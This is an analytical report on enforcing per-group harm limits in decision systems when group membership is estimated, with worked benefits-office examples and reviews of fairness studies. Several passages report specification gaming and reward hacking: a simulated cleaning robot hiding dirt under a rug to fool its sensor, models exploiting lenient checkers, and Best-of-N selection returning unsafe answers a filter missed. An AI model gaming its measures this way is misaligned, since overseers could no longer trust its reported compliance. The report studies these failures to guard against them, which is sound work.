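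OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studied unequal treatment without classifying users. The researchers took real requests to ChatGPT, generated answers to each one under different user names, and had a second model compare the answers. When a user asked an older model for simple "ECE" projects, the answer was about early childhood education for Jessica and about electrical and computer engineering for William. Harmful stereotypes accounted for less than 1% of the differences that names caused.

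Because the researchers choose the name, they don't need to know who the user is. The test measures how the chatbot treats a name, so it suits harms caused by perceived group membership. It cannot detect harms with other causes, such as dialect or the subjects people ask about.

Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues studied those other cues in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), using artificial conversations that contained stereotypical hints and examining both the models' answers and their internal states. The models inferred demographic characteristics from the hints, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity. A designer who used such a model to fill in missing labels would build stereotypes into the membership function. The function could classify women who talk about engineering as men, and harm to them would then not count towards the limit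 for women.

### Who gets the wrong label

BISG's overall error rate on Florida voter data is 15.1%, according to *STRATA* (2025), but an overall rate doesn't show how errors differ by race. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that BISG's errors are strongly correlated with race.

Jeffrey Lockhart, Molly King and Christin Munsch compared name-based guesses with the self-descriptions of 19,924 scholars in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (2023). They tested four tools for gender and four for race or ethnicity, and found that error rates differed greatly between demographic groups. One reason is that some names reveal less about a person than others. For example, a woman's name and a man's name that can be told apart in Chinese characters may be spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet.

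Marriage creates another pattern. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six southern states, which record the race that voters report. The version of BISG with first names classified these shares of voters correctly:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
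| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Many women take their husband's surname, so an estimate based on surname reflects his race instead of theirs. Dasanaike compared the old and new surnames of women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The new surname correctly classified only 10.9% of the Hispanic women, compared with 50.6% for the old one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Women who share a surname with a partner of another race account for about half of the accuracy gap between Asian women and men. The cause of the rest is unclear.

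These errors matter most if the misclassified women also fare differently. Suppose a quarter of the Asian women who claim benefits have the surname of a husband of another race. They lose 20 days on average, perhaps because their documents carry two surnames, and the others lose 8. The true average is 11 days, which breaks the limit. Now suppose BISG gives the first group an average probability of 0.1 of being Asian and the second 0.7. If each woman counts in proportion to her probability, the estimated average is

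(0.25 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.75 × 0.7 × 8) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.7) ≈ 8.5 days

and the system appears to comply. Dasanaike's formula for this bias multiplies three things: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the probability, and how differently the women fare. If any of them is zero, the bias disappears.

The error can make gender gaps look larger or smaller than they are. Among Asian voters, a leading statistical method made the gender gap in party support look nearly twice as large, while correcting for married surnames more than tripled the estimated gender gap in turnout. The best correction is to use the surname from before marriage, but a rule that looks for it in the middle-name field recovered only a fifth of the known cases in North Carolina. Ignoring married surnames altogether makes individual guesses worse, though it can improve group averages.

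If people are harmed because of the name itself, however, the label inferred from the name is the right one to use, even when it misstates the person's ethnicity. A landlord who rejects applicants with Spanish surnames may turn away a white woman called Garcia but not a Hispanic woman called Smith.

### From probabilities to labels

Auditors often turn probabilities into yes-or-no labels, for instance by counting everyone whose probability of being Black is above 50% as Black. This erases the difference between a 51% chance and a 99% chance. Imana and colleagues applied this rule to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black. The probabilities must have been too high, because more than half of the people with a better than 50% chance of being Black should have been Black.

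Suppose the benefits office had these error rates, and Black claimants lost an average of 14 days while everyone else lost 4. If the labelling errors are unrelated to harm, claimants labelled Black would lose an average of 9 days, because half of them are not Black, and those labelled white would lose 5.4. The measured gap would be about 3.5 days instead of 10. The system would appear to meet a 10-day limit on each group's average loss, even though the true average for Black claimants exceeds it by 4 days.

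Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved a general bound in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. When there are two groups and the labeling errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap differs from the true gap by at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two labels' error rates. Here that limit is 10 × (0.50 + 0.14), or about 6.5 days, and it grows with the true gap. In a test on the COMPAS data, with race guessed from surnames, models with true disparities above 0.10 appeared to have disparities of 0.02. The guesses also made the less fair of two types of model appear fairer.

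Imana and colleagues studied audits in which a researcher shows two advertisements to the same audience at the same time and compares the racial mix of who sees each. They proved that errors in the race labels cannot create a difference if the platform treats both races alike, and that these errors always shrink a real difference. In simulations, the shrinkage made audits miss discrimination when it was slight or the audience was small. Adjusting the counts for known error rates allowed the audits to detect it. The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, not to the names and addresses used to assign the labels.

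Without that assumption, labels can exaggerate harm. Suppose one neighbourhood has 50 Black and 10 white claimants, and another has 50 Black and 390 white claimants. Claimants of both races lose an average of 16 days in the first neighbourhood, where the local office is slow, and 2 days in the second. Black claimants lose an average of 9 days overall, so the system meets its limit. But a BISG label would probably pick out only the first neighbourhood, where the average is 16 days, and miss the Black claimants in the second, who fare better.

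Jiahao Chen and colleagues analysed this problem in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using mortgage applications with location as the proxy for race. They found that labels generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. They proposed instead weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group. Each claimant in the first neighbourhood would then count as 50/60 of a Black claimant, and each in the second as 50/440. The weighted average is 9 days, which matches the true average.

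The weighted estimate is right because race makes no difference within either neighbourhood. Suppose instead that Black claimants lose 16 days and white claimants 4 in the first neighbourhood, and 8 and 2 in the second. Black claimants then lose 12 days on average, but the weighted estimate is 8.3. Chen and colleagues showed that the bias of weighting depends on how much harm varies with race among people with the same proxies. Weighting therefore understates harm to Black people when a system treats them worse than their white neighbours, which is when a limit matters most.

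An estimated disparity can be useful even if only its direction is right. According to Imana and colleagues, a study of Uber users by Rieke and others found that race inference sometimes overstated and sometimes understated disparities, but could still help show which group fared worse. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but enforcing a 10-day limit requires knowing the size of the harm.

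### Whether inference wrongs people

People who keep their sexuality from a government office may have good reasons. If the office uses an algorithm to infer it from their partner's name, it takes away their decision whether to disclose it. A correct guess could expose them to family or officials who would hurt them, while a wrong one gives the office a false record about something important. On this view, the inference itself wrongs them, even if the office means to protect them and nobody else sees it.

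The usual reply is that an organization cannot limit harm it does not measure. If a benefits office refuses to estimate race, its model can still pick up race through addresses, but the office will not be able to tell. EU legislators accepted a version of this argument when they called bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest" in the Digital Omnibus.

The reply is persuasive about measuring averages, because an analyst can calculate a weighted average and then delete the probabilities, leaving no lasting label on anyone. Zhu and colleagues even recommend inaccurate proxies, so that a guess about one person reveals little. If three proxies make independent errors, an analyst can use how often they agree and disagree to estimate each one's error rates, and then correct the group figures. One of their tests used proxies that were only about 69% accurate. But three proxies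 that all rely on surnames would share many mistakes, so the correction could fail.

Enforcing a limit is harder to defend, because an estimate of a claimant's race then affects whether the system checks that claimant. The claimant can fairly object that the office never asked about their race.

The right method also depends on the characteristic. BISG uses surnames and addresses that the office already holds, and few people can or want to hide their race from everyone they meet. No census table links surnames to sexual orientation, so a system would have to infer it from more intimate evidence, such as messages or browsing. It would be better to survey claimants anonymously about their sexuality and how many days of payment they lost. By the sample-size formula for a single group, about 740 gay respondents would be enough to estimate their average loss to within 2.5 days, if those who answer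 are similar to those who do not. The survey could show that gay claimants lose too much, but the system could not use it to work out which checks to drop.

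## How a system can meet every limit and still harm people

An auditor's labelling errors distort the measurement of past harm. If a system trains on the same labels, the errors also affect who gets harmed, because the penalties depend on the labels rather than on true group membership. The system can then meet every limit while its worst effects fall on people the labels miss. The Lagrangian gives the exact penalty for harming each person, which shows where protection is weakest.

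### The price of harm to one person

The average harm to group g is the sum of its members' expected harms, h_i, divided by n_g. Putting this into the Lagrangian and collecting the terms for each person gives

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ_i p_i h_i + Σ_g λ_g d_g

where

p_i = the sum of λ_g / n_g over the listed groups that contain i

The last term in L stays fixed while the policy trains, so p_i is the full penalty for one more unit of harm to person i.

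In the benefits example, suppose the multiplier is £840 for the 100 over-65s and £1,000 for the 500 women. A lost day then costs £8.40 if the claimant is a man over 65, £2 if a younger woman, £10.40 if a woman over 65, and nothing if a younger man.

A group's multiplier falls to zero when the group's average stays below its limit, so belonging to a listed group does not guarantee a positive price. If women lost only 7 days on average, a younger woman would have the same price as a younger man.

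When the labels are estimates, the sum uses the estimated groups. If BISG classifies a Black claimant as white, the system applies the price for white claimants to them and counts their losses towards the white average.

### When harm moves to people with a low price

Giving no weight to harm to a person leaves them unprotected, but it does not automatically increase that harm. Suppose the office has enough caseworkers to make every worthwhile check. It already checks each younger man from whom it expects to recover more than the check costs, so a limit for the over-65s doesn't change which younger men it checks. But if the office can make only 200 checks, each check that the limit prevents it from making on an older claimant can be used on someone else.

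Even with a fixed number of checks, a system can shift harm to the people it is penalized least for harming, but only if avoiding harm to them reduces its reward, observable features distinguish them from others, and its policy can act on those features.

Avoiding harm does not always reduce reward. If nearly all younger men file sound claims, checking them recovers little, so a system will run few such checks even if it faces no penalty for harming them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, found that harm also depended on what was rewarded in a language model. Their system writes several answers to a harmful request, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. The filter misses some unsafe answers. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that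 a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% when the system wrote one answer to 13.4% when it wrote 256. With another reward model, the share fell to 6.8%, although the candidate answers and the filter were the same. Writing more answers increased the unsafe share only when the reward model gave high scores to the unsafe answers that the filter missed.

If unsafe answers that pass the filter also score well, a low error rate gives little protection. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The chance that at least one appears among N answers is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a measure can be accurate on average and still fail under optimisation, because the optimiser can concentrate on the cases where the error is large.

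Observable features often predict label errors. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2023) found that BISG is most likely to misclassify minorities as white if they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that in North Carolina, BISG misclassifies about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. A Black claimant's address therefore reveals a good deal about whether their label is correct.

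Better estimates weaken this pattern. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) substantially reduced the link between errors and income by making better use of names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that a language model roughly halved the link for Black voters in three southern states, but for Hispanic voters its errors were sometimes more closely tied to income than BISG's.

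A policy can act on these patterns without using race or surnames. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* linked North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. Errors in estimated race varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premium differences that the statistical controls did not explain. An insurer that prices by area may therefore treat mislabelled people differently without knowing they are mislabelled. Restricting the policy's inputs would make this harder, but would also discard information the insurer uses for legitimate reasons.

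Research on small-business lending suggests that the choice of label could affect who gets loans. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, concluded that basing regulation on self-identified race instead of BISG estimates would increase lending to Black borrowers and shift lending towards affluent areas, where BISG most often fails to identify Black people. BISG also understated the racial gap in approval rates. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* reports a gap of 1.4 percentage points using BISG and 2.3 points using estimates from photographs.

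### A limit met on the wrong people

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claimants belong to a group whose membership the office has to estimate. The labels identify 160 of them correctly, miss 40, and wrongly include 40 other people. The office sets a 10-day limit for the people labelled as members and another for everyone else. The system then produces these average losses:

| | True members | Non-members |
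|---|---|---|
| Labelled as members | 160 people, 12 days | 40 people, 2 days |
| Not labelled as members | 40 people, 48 days | 760 people, 8 days |

The average for the labelled group is (160 × 12 + 40 × 2) / 200 = 10 days. For everyone else it is (40 × 48 + 760 × 8) / 800 = 10 days. Both estimated groups meet their limits exactly, but the true members lose an average of (160 × 12 + 40 × 48) / 200 = 19.2 days. The labels misidentify the group, and the fifth of the true members they miss bear half of the true group's harm.

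Ordinary optimisation could produce this result if past data suggest that checks on true members recover more money. If the two multipliers are equal, the system weights a lost day four times as heavily for someone labelled as a member, because the labelled group is a quarter of the size of the other. It therefore checks nearly all missed members, who have a high expected recovery and a low weight, and hardly any wrongly labelled non-members, who have a low expected recovery and a high weight.

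The true average exceeds the limit by 9.2 days, and the missed members account for 7.6 of those days. The other 1.6 days come from dilution, because the wrongly labelled people lose so little that the correctly labelled members can lose 12 days each without pushing the labelled average above 10.

The result would be much milder if the errors were random and the system could neither see the labels nor predict the errors when choosing whom to check. Missed members would then lose as much on average as correctly labelled ones, say a days, and wrongly labelled people would lose as much as other non-members, say b days. The limit on the labelled group would require

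0.8a + 0.2b ≤ 10

so a could be at most 12.5 days, even if non-members lost nothing. If the system can predict the errors, the true average can reach 20 days, which is also the most that a theorem by Wang and colleagues permits for labels with this error rate.

Random errors in group labels can still defeat a limit. Wang and colleagues randomly changed the group labels of 10% to 50% of people in two datasets, one on income and one on credit-card default, then trained classifiers under parity constraints based on the altered labels. The classifiers satisfied the constraints for the altered groups, but their violations for the true groups grew as the share of changed labels rose. Mislabeling dilutes each group with members of other groups, which can cause this even if the classifier never learns who has the wrong label.

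Random labeling errors also become more dangerous if the system has access to the labels. It can then easily pick out a member mislabeled as a non-member, because that person's records resemble those of other members.

### Random and exploitable errors in training

The difference between random and predictable errors also appears in language model training. Developers often reward a model for answers that an automatic checker accepts, and the checker sometimes makes mistakes. These mistakes affect a reward rather than a harm limit, but they show when a learning system exploits a faulty measure.

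*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong answers that a model can learn to get accepted are more damaging, and can stop its progress or ruin its performance even if they are rare at first. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that random error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by about one percentage point in one coding test, but it does not claim a general threshold.

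In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", a model learned to write imitation code and then give an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly and reached 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. By analogy, a benefits system may not learn to use a feature that only loosely predicts which members have the wrong label.

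A wrong group label usually lasts longer than these random errors, because the same claimant has it in every round. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such persistent errors by comparing coding models trained on a weak test suite, which accepted the same wrong programs every time, with models trained on much more thorough tests. The weak suite inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points in their success rates on new problems.

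Exploitation did not grow over 400 training steps, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might give a different result. The experiment still suggests that a system's existing behavior could harm group members whom the labels miss, even if the system never learns to exploit those gaps.

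### Moving people out of a group

A group's average can also fall because its membership changes. Suppose a listed group of 100 people loses 12 days on average, with 40 members losing 18 days each and 60 losing 8. If someone moves the 40 into another category, the group's average falls to 8 days and the system meets its limit, even though nobody has lost fewer days.

Moving just 25 of the 40 would lower the average to exactly 10. The receiving group's average may barely change. If the other 900 claimants lose 7 days on average, adding the 40 raises their average only to about 7.5. If the receiving group had averaged more than 18 days, both averages would have fallen, an effect statisticians call the Will Rogers phenomenon.

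A system can meet every limit and still harm people when whoever benefits from a lower group average also decides who belongs to the group. For example, an office that decides who counts as disabled could reassess the claimants who have lost the most days and rule that they are not disabled. A system could do the same without an official's involvement if it trained its membership model together with its policy. Lowering the membership probability of someone whose losses exceed the group average lowers that average, so training would tend to push the most harmed people out of the group.

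In the American criminal justice system, agencies record the race of the people they deal with. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, describe how operational concerns limit corrections to those records. This shows that an institution can control the labels used to judge it, though it is not evidence that any agency has changed them to improve its figures.

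*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a similar trick with a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of which contain dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty. After training on this count, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Its sensor score was 23 out of a maximum of 24.

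Osei then penalised covering dirt and failing to deliver dirt already picked up. The new robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because this robot also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both robots worked on a single layout.

In the simulation, the sensor's measured improvement always equals the dirt delivered plus the dirt covered or left undelivered. An auditor checking a harm limit can similarly divide a fall in a group's average by recalculating the average with the group's original membership. In the example of 100 people, the recalculated average is still 12 days, so the whole four-day improvement comes from reclassification.

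### Extreme harm within an average

Even with perfect labels, a limit on a group's average harm restricts how many people can suffer a severe loss, but not how severe that loss can be. If the limit is d, at most a share d/H of the group can suffer harm of H or more. With an average limit of 10 days, one person in 20 can lose 200 days.

Suppose an ordinary check leaves an older claimant without payment for 50 days and recovers £300, while a full investigation does so for 200 days and recovers £2,000. The limit allows the 100 claimants over 65 to lose a combined 1,000 days of payments. Twenty checks would recover £6,000 and five investigations £10,000, so the system chooses the investigations, and five people go without payment for more than six months.

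This happens because the Lagrangian penalizes a person's first lost day as much as their two-hundredth. It can happen only if some members' lost days are worth more to the system than others' and there is no separate cap on each person's loss. The harm may also fall on an entire intersectional subgroup, as in the four-cell example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that group-based criteria do not account for inequality within a group.

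Squaring the length of each loss would make a 200-day loss count 16 times as much as a 50-day loss, instead of four times as much. The designer would then have to defend the claim that the longer loss is that much worse.

### Refusing to serve the group

A system can meet a limit on a protected group's total harm by serving fewer members of the group. Suppose a bank has 200 disabled customers who pay an average of £100 a year in overdraft fees, and a new limit caps the group's total fees at £10,000 a year. The bank could halve the fees or close half the accounts. Either choice would reduce its fee income by £10,000. But if each account loses the bank £20 a year before fees are counted, closing 100 of them would also save £2,000, so the bank would make more money by closing accounts than by halving fees.

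The gap therefore exists only if the measure of harm leaves out the harm of refusal and serving members without harming them is unprofitable. A limit on average harm may not close it. If the bank divides the remaining fees by the original 200 customers, closing half the accounts cuts the average from £100 to £50. If it divides by the current customers, the average stays at £100 when everyone pays the same fees, but when fees differ, the bank can lower the average by closing the accounts with the highest fees.

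The original divisor was safer in the earlier example of claimants falling into debt because it stopped the system from diluting the average with new members, but here it hides the closures. The designer can instead count a refusal as a harm or require the bank to keep serving a minimum number of members.

A system can meet a parity constraint even more simply by levelling down. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that gave everyone a negative result violated none of the constraints. An advertising platform can close a gap between groups in who sees an advertisement by showing it to fewer people in the better-served group.

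Each gap needs a different check:

| Gap | Conditions | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm moves to people with a low price | Avoiding harm to them costs reward, features distinguish them, and the policy can use those features | Compare their losses with and without the limits |
| The labels miss the people harmed | Label errors are linked to the harm | Collect true membership for a random sample |
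| People leave the group on paper | Whoever benefits from a lower average can change the labels | Recalculate with the original membership |
| A few members suffer extreme harm | Their losses bring more reward, and individual losses have no cap | Report the largest losses beside the average |
| The system refuses to serve members | Refusal does not count as harm, and harmless service does not pay | Count applications, refusals and closures |

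### Errors in the estimate of harm

The system may also underestimate the harm itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, it usually trains a model to predict the future harm, or "cost", of each action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared these predictions with true costs averaged over 1,000 runs. Under two standard training methods, the predictions were consistently too low. Dangerous situations therefore looked safe, and the policy was more likely to enter them.

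The bias can arise even if the original errors average zero. Suppose two checks would each delay a claimant by 10 days, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 days too high or 2 days too low. If the system picks the check with the lower estimate, that estimate is 12 days only when both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8 days. The chosen check's estimate therefore averages 9 days, while the true delay is 10. If the errors were twice as large, the average estimate would be 8. Estimates for groups with little data are likely to have larger errors, so a system may underestimate the harm to those groups by more.

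Gao and colleagues reduced violations by storing past unsafe situations and penalizing similar ones. However, errors in the measured constraint can also lead a system to take fewer risks than it safely could. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a simulated path planner and found that errors in its estimated distance from obstacles made it too cautious, but that it repeatedly broke its constraints when its motion model used the wrong speed.

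Measuring the true harm afterwards may not help if the system cannot trace it to the decisions that caused it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions. The safe action earns nothing, while the unsafe one earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of harm. The limit on harm is zero, but the system's model has never encountered the harm and predicts none from either action. After every round, real violations raise the multiplier on predicted harm. Because the predicted harm is zero, the unsafe action still scores higher, however high the multiplier rises.

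The labelling example has a similar weakness. Suppose a survey shows that true members lose an average of 19.2 days, and the office raises the labelled group's multiplier until that average falls to 10. The missed members could still lose 48 days each, while the correctly labelled members' average falls from 12 days to half a day. The true group would then meet its limit, but the people who most needed help would get almost none. If the labels missed 60 of the 200 members instead of 40, the true average would be at least 14.4 days even if the labelled members lost nothing, so the office would keep raising the multiplier without ever meeting the limit.

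### Tests on estimated groups

Limits on estimated groups can still help. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, adjusted a classifier that recommends local businesses so that small, medium and large firms would each get an accurate share of recommendations. They used the number of user-uploaded photos as a proxy for a firm's size. This reduced the average error in the shares from 9.28 percentage points to 6.63, while adjusting for actual size reduced it to 0.31. They also showed that a sufficiently poor proxy can make both fairness and accuracy worse than they would be with no constraint.

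*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) found such failures in practice when it combined five methods of guessing demographics with a fair-ranking algorithm. Errors in the guesses could invalidate the algorithm's guarantees in ways that were hard to predict. In a dataset of equestrians, the ordinary ranking did not disadvantage Hispanic men, but the algorithm's ranking did.

The evidence that learning systems would exploit per-group harm limits is indirect. The tests on estimated groups used classifiers and rankings, while the studies of exploitation used simulated robots and language models and did not involve demographic groups. None of them trained a system under a cap on harm to each demographic group and measured the harm to members who were not labeled as belonging to their group. A direct test would train the same system twice, once with true group labels and once with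 estimated ones, and compare the harm to those members.

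## Making limits hold for the true groups when labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues proved that, for classifiers, there is a limit to how far harm to a true group can exceed harm to the estimated one, even without a direct test. This limit depends on how widely harm varies between people and how much the two groups differ. Several methods build on this result to keep harm to true groups within set limits, but they sacrifice more performance as the labels get worse.

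### The bound

Suppose a system keeps the average harm to an estimated group at or below d. The average harm to the true group is then at most

d + R × D

where R is the gap between the greatest and the least harm to any person. D is the total variation distance between the groups, which runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups with nothing in common.

If both groups have n members, the proof is short:

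1. Suppose the labels miss m true members. Because the groups are the same size, the labels must also wrongly include m other people.
2. People who belong to both groups add the same number of days to both totals, so only the missed members and the wrongly included people can make the totals differ.
3. Pair each missed member with a wrongly included person. The missed member loses at most R more days than the other person.
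4. The true group's total therefore exceeds the estimated group's by at most m × R, and its average by at most R × m/n.

In the labelling example, the labels miss 40 of the 200 true members, and average losses range from 2 to 48 days. The true group's average loss can therefore exceed the labelled group's by at most (48 − 2) × 40/200 = 9.2 days. The actual difference equals this maximum, with averages of 19.2 and 10 days, because the missed members lose the most and the wrongly included people lose the least.

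Wang and colleagues' general version compares the two groups' records, so people with identical records are interchangeable. If the missed members have the same mix of records as the wrongly included people, D is zero and the errors make no difference. If the records include the group label itself, D equals the full share of members who are mislabelled.

This shortcut depends on the estimated and true groups being the same size. Suppose the labels cover all 200 members of the true group but also include 200 other people. D is then 0.5, even though no member is missed. If members lose 20 days each and the others lose none, the average loss is 10 days in the estimated group and 20 in the true group.

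### The cost of a safety margin

The simplest way to protect the true group is to lower the limit by the largest possible excess. To guarantee the true group a limit of 10 days in the labelling example, the office would set the estimated group's limit at 0.8 days. The 200 labelled people could then lose 160 days in total, enough for about three checks instead of 40.

Even this guarantee fails if a new policy widens the range of harm. A check adds 50 days, so a system that checked every member the labels miss could produce a range of 50, and the office would have to set the limit at zero. When harm can run from 0 to R, lowering the limit can keep the true average within d only if the labels miss no more than d/R of the members, or 20% here. BISG has a 40% error rate for Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas. At that rate, the true average could reach 20 days even if the system never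 checked anyone labelled as Black.

The office also has to estimate the error rate. If a survey of 100 members finds 20 mislabelled, the true share could plausibly be 28%, which is too high for any limit to work. Reducing the range of harm may be cheaper. If the office caps each claimant's chance of a check at 50%, nobody's expected loss exceeds 25 days. With 20% of members mislabelled, the possible excess then falls to 5 days, and the office can set the limit at 5 days instead of zero.

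These margins are large because they allow for the worst possible errors. If the errors were random and the system could not predict them, a limit of 8 days would be enough.

Lowering the limit only part of the way can increase harm to the true group. Suppose the system makes a fixed number of checks and has a limit only for the labelled group. The 160 correctly labelled members receive 20 checks, the 40 wrongly labelled people 20, and the 40 missed members 8. The labelled group averages 10 days and the true group 7. If the office lowers the limit to 5 days, the system might drop the 20 checks on wrongly labelled people, because those checks recover the least, and check 20 more missed members instead. The labelled group then meets the stricter limit, but the true group's average rises from 7 days to 12.

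Gupta and colleagues gave a similar warning, based on a geometric argument. They treated the limits for the true groups and for the proxy groups as two regions of acceptable model settings. If the regions overlap, and some simplifying assumptions hold, moving to the nearest setting that satisfies the proxy limits cannot take the model further from the overlap. The move can still worsen results for the true groups if the overlap is far from the best setting for those groups. They concluded that a few loose proxy limits are fairly safe, but that many strict ones "might actually hurt". They inferred this from a simplified model, and results for the true groups improved in most of their experiments.

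### Training against the worst possible group

Wang and colleagues' first method avoids a fixed margin by looking for the most harmed group that the labels could be hiding. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst case within a given distance of the data:

1. Estimate γ, the share of the true group's members that the labels miss.
2. Give every labelled person equal weight in the group's average.
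3. Move up to γ of the total weight between people so as to raise the average as much as possible. This takes weight from the least harmed labelled people and gives it to the most harmed people anywhere in the data.
4. Compare the resulting average with the limit and adjust the group's multiplier.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its errors plus the penalty on this worst-case average, then return to step 3.

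In the labelling example, step 3 moves a fifth of the weight from people who lose 2 days to people who lose 48. The worst-case average is then 19.2 days, the same as the true group's average. Training then reduces harm to the hardest-hit people, even though nobody knows they belong to the group.

The robust limit can be much less restrictive than a flat limit of 0.8 days. If every claimant has a one-in-five chance of a check, everyone's expected loss is 10 days, so moving weight between claimants leaves the average unchanged. The robust limit therefore allows this lottery, which the flat limit forbids.

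The method is still too cautious in some cases because it can move a fifth of the weight onto one badly harmed person, as if that person were 40 members.

### What two datasets can establish

A more precise method uses the bounds that Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) derived in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. They considered an auditor with two separate datasets, one containing decisions and proxies, such as addresses, and the other containing proxies and group membership. Neither dataset contains both decisions and membership.

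Suppose the first neighbourhood has 100 claimants, of whom 60 are Black, and the system checks 20 people there. Anywhere from none to all of those 20 could be Black. The second neighbourhood also has 100 claimants and 20 checks, but 95 of its claimants are Black. At least 15 of the people checked there must be Black, since only five claimants are not.

Across both neighbourhoods, between 15 and 40 checks fall on the 155 Black claimants, so their average loss is between 4.8 and 12.9 days. Weighting each check by the probability that the person is Black gives 31 checks and an average of 10 days. The system appears to comply by this estimate, but the true average could be anywhere in that range. To guarantee the limit, the office would have to reduce the maximum number of checks that could fall on Black claimants from 40 to 31.

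Kallus and colleagues call such ranges partial-identification sets. More data of the same kind cannot narrow them, because neither dataset records both membership and decisions. The range shrinks to a single value if the proxies perfectly predict either membership or the decision, or if the auditor assumes that membership and decisions are unrelated among people with the same proxy values. Kallus and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in many cases.

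Using location and income as proxies for race gave wide ranges for mortgage lending. Genetic proxies gave much narrower ranges for doses of the blood-thinner warfarin. The uncertainty has practical consequences, since the CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

### Soft assignment

Wang and colleagues turned this auditing method into a way to train a model. Their soft-assignment method gives each person a probability of belonging to each true group, instead of a single label:

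1. In a small sample with both true and estimated labels, measure how often each estimated group contains members of each true group.
2. In the main dataset, count the decisions and outcomes for each estimated group.
3. Find the set of membership probabilities that agree with both. The probabilities may differ between people who receive different decisions.
4. From that set, use linear programming to choose the probabilities that imply the most harm to the true groups.
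5. Adjust the model and the multipliers to reduce that harm, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose the system checks 20 labelled people and 20 others, without using a lottery. The office knows from the small sample that true members make up 80% of the labelled people and 5% of everyone else. All 40 people checked could be members, so the true average is at most 10 days. Soft assignment gives this figure, but the weight-moving method gives 15 because it can move an extra fifth of the group's weight onto people who were checked.

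One version of soft assignment provably gets close to the best model that meets the limits, but each step requires solving a problem that may be intractable. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version that lacks this guarantee.

### Tests on income and credit data

Their first test used census records of 48,842 Americans to predict who earned over $50,000. The model had to identify high earners in each of three racial groups at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate. The second test used data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan to predict defaults, with groups based on education. The permitted margin was 3 points and applied to both true and false positive rates.

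With correct labels, the fairness constraints hardly changed the error rates. The income model's error rate was 14.6% with the constraints and 14.5% without them, and the credit model's was 18.0% either way. The table gives each robust method's error rate with 10% to 50% of the group labels randomly changed. The number in brackets is the number of percentage points by which the worst result for a true group exceeded the permitted margin, and a negative number means the model complied.

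| Labels changed | Income: worst-case group | Income: soft assignment | Credit: worst-case group | Credit: soft assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% (+0.2) | 14.8% (−4.8) | 20.6% (−0.6) | 18.2% (0.0) |
| 20% | 20.0% (−4.5) | 15.7% (−4.8) | 20.9% (−0.8) | 18.2% (+0.4) |
| 30% | 21.6% (−4.4) | 15.8% (+0.2) | 21.2% (−0.6) | 19.8% (−2.5) |
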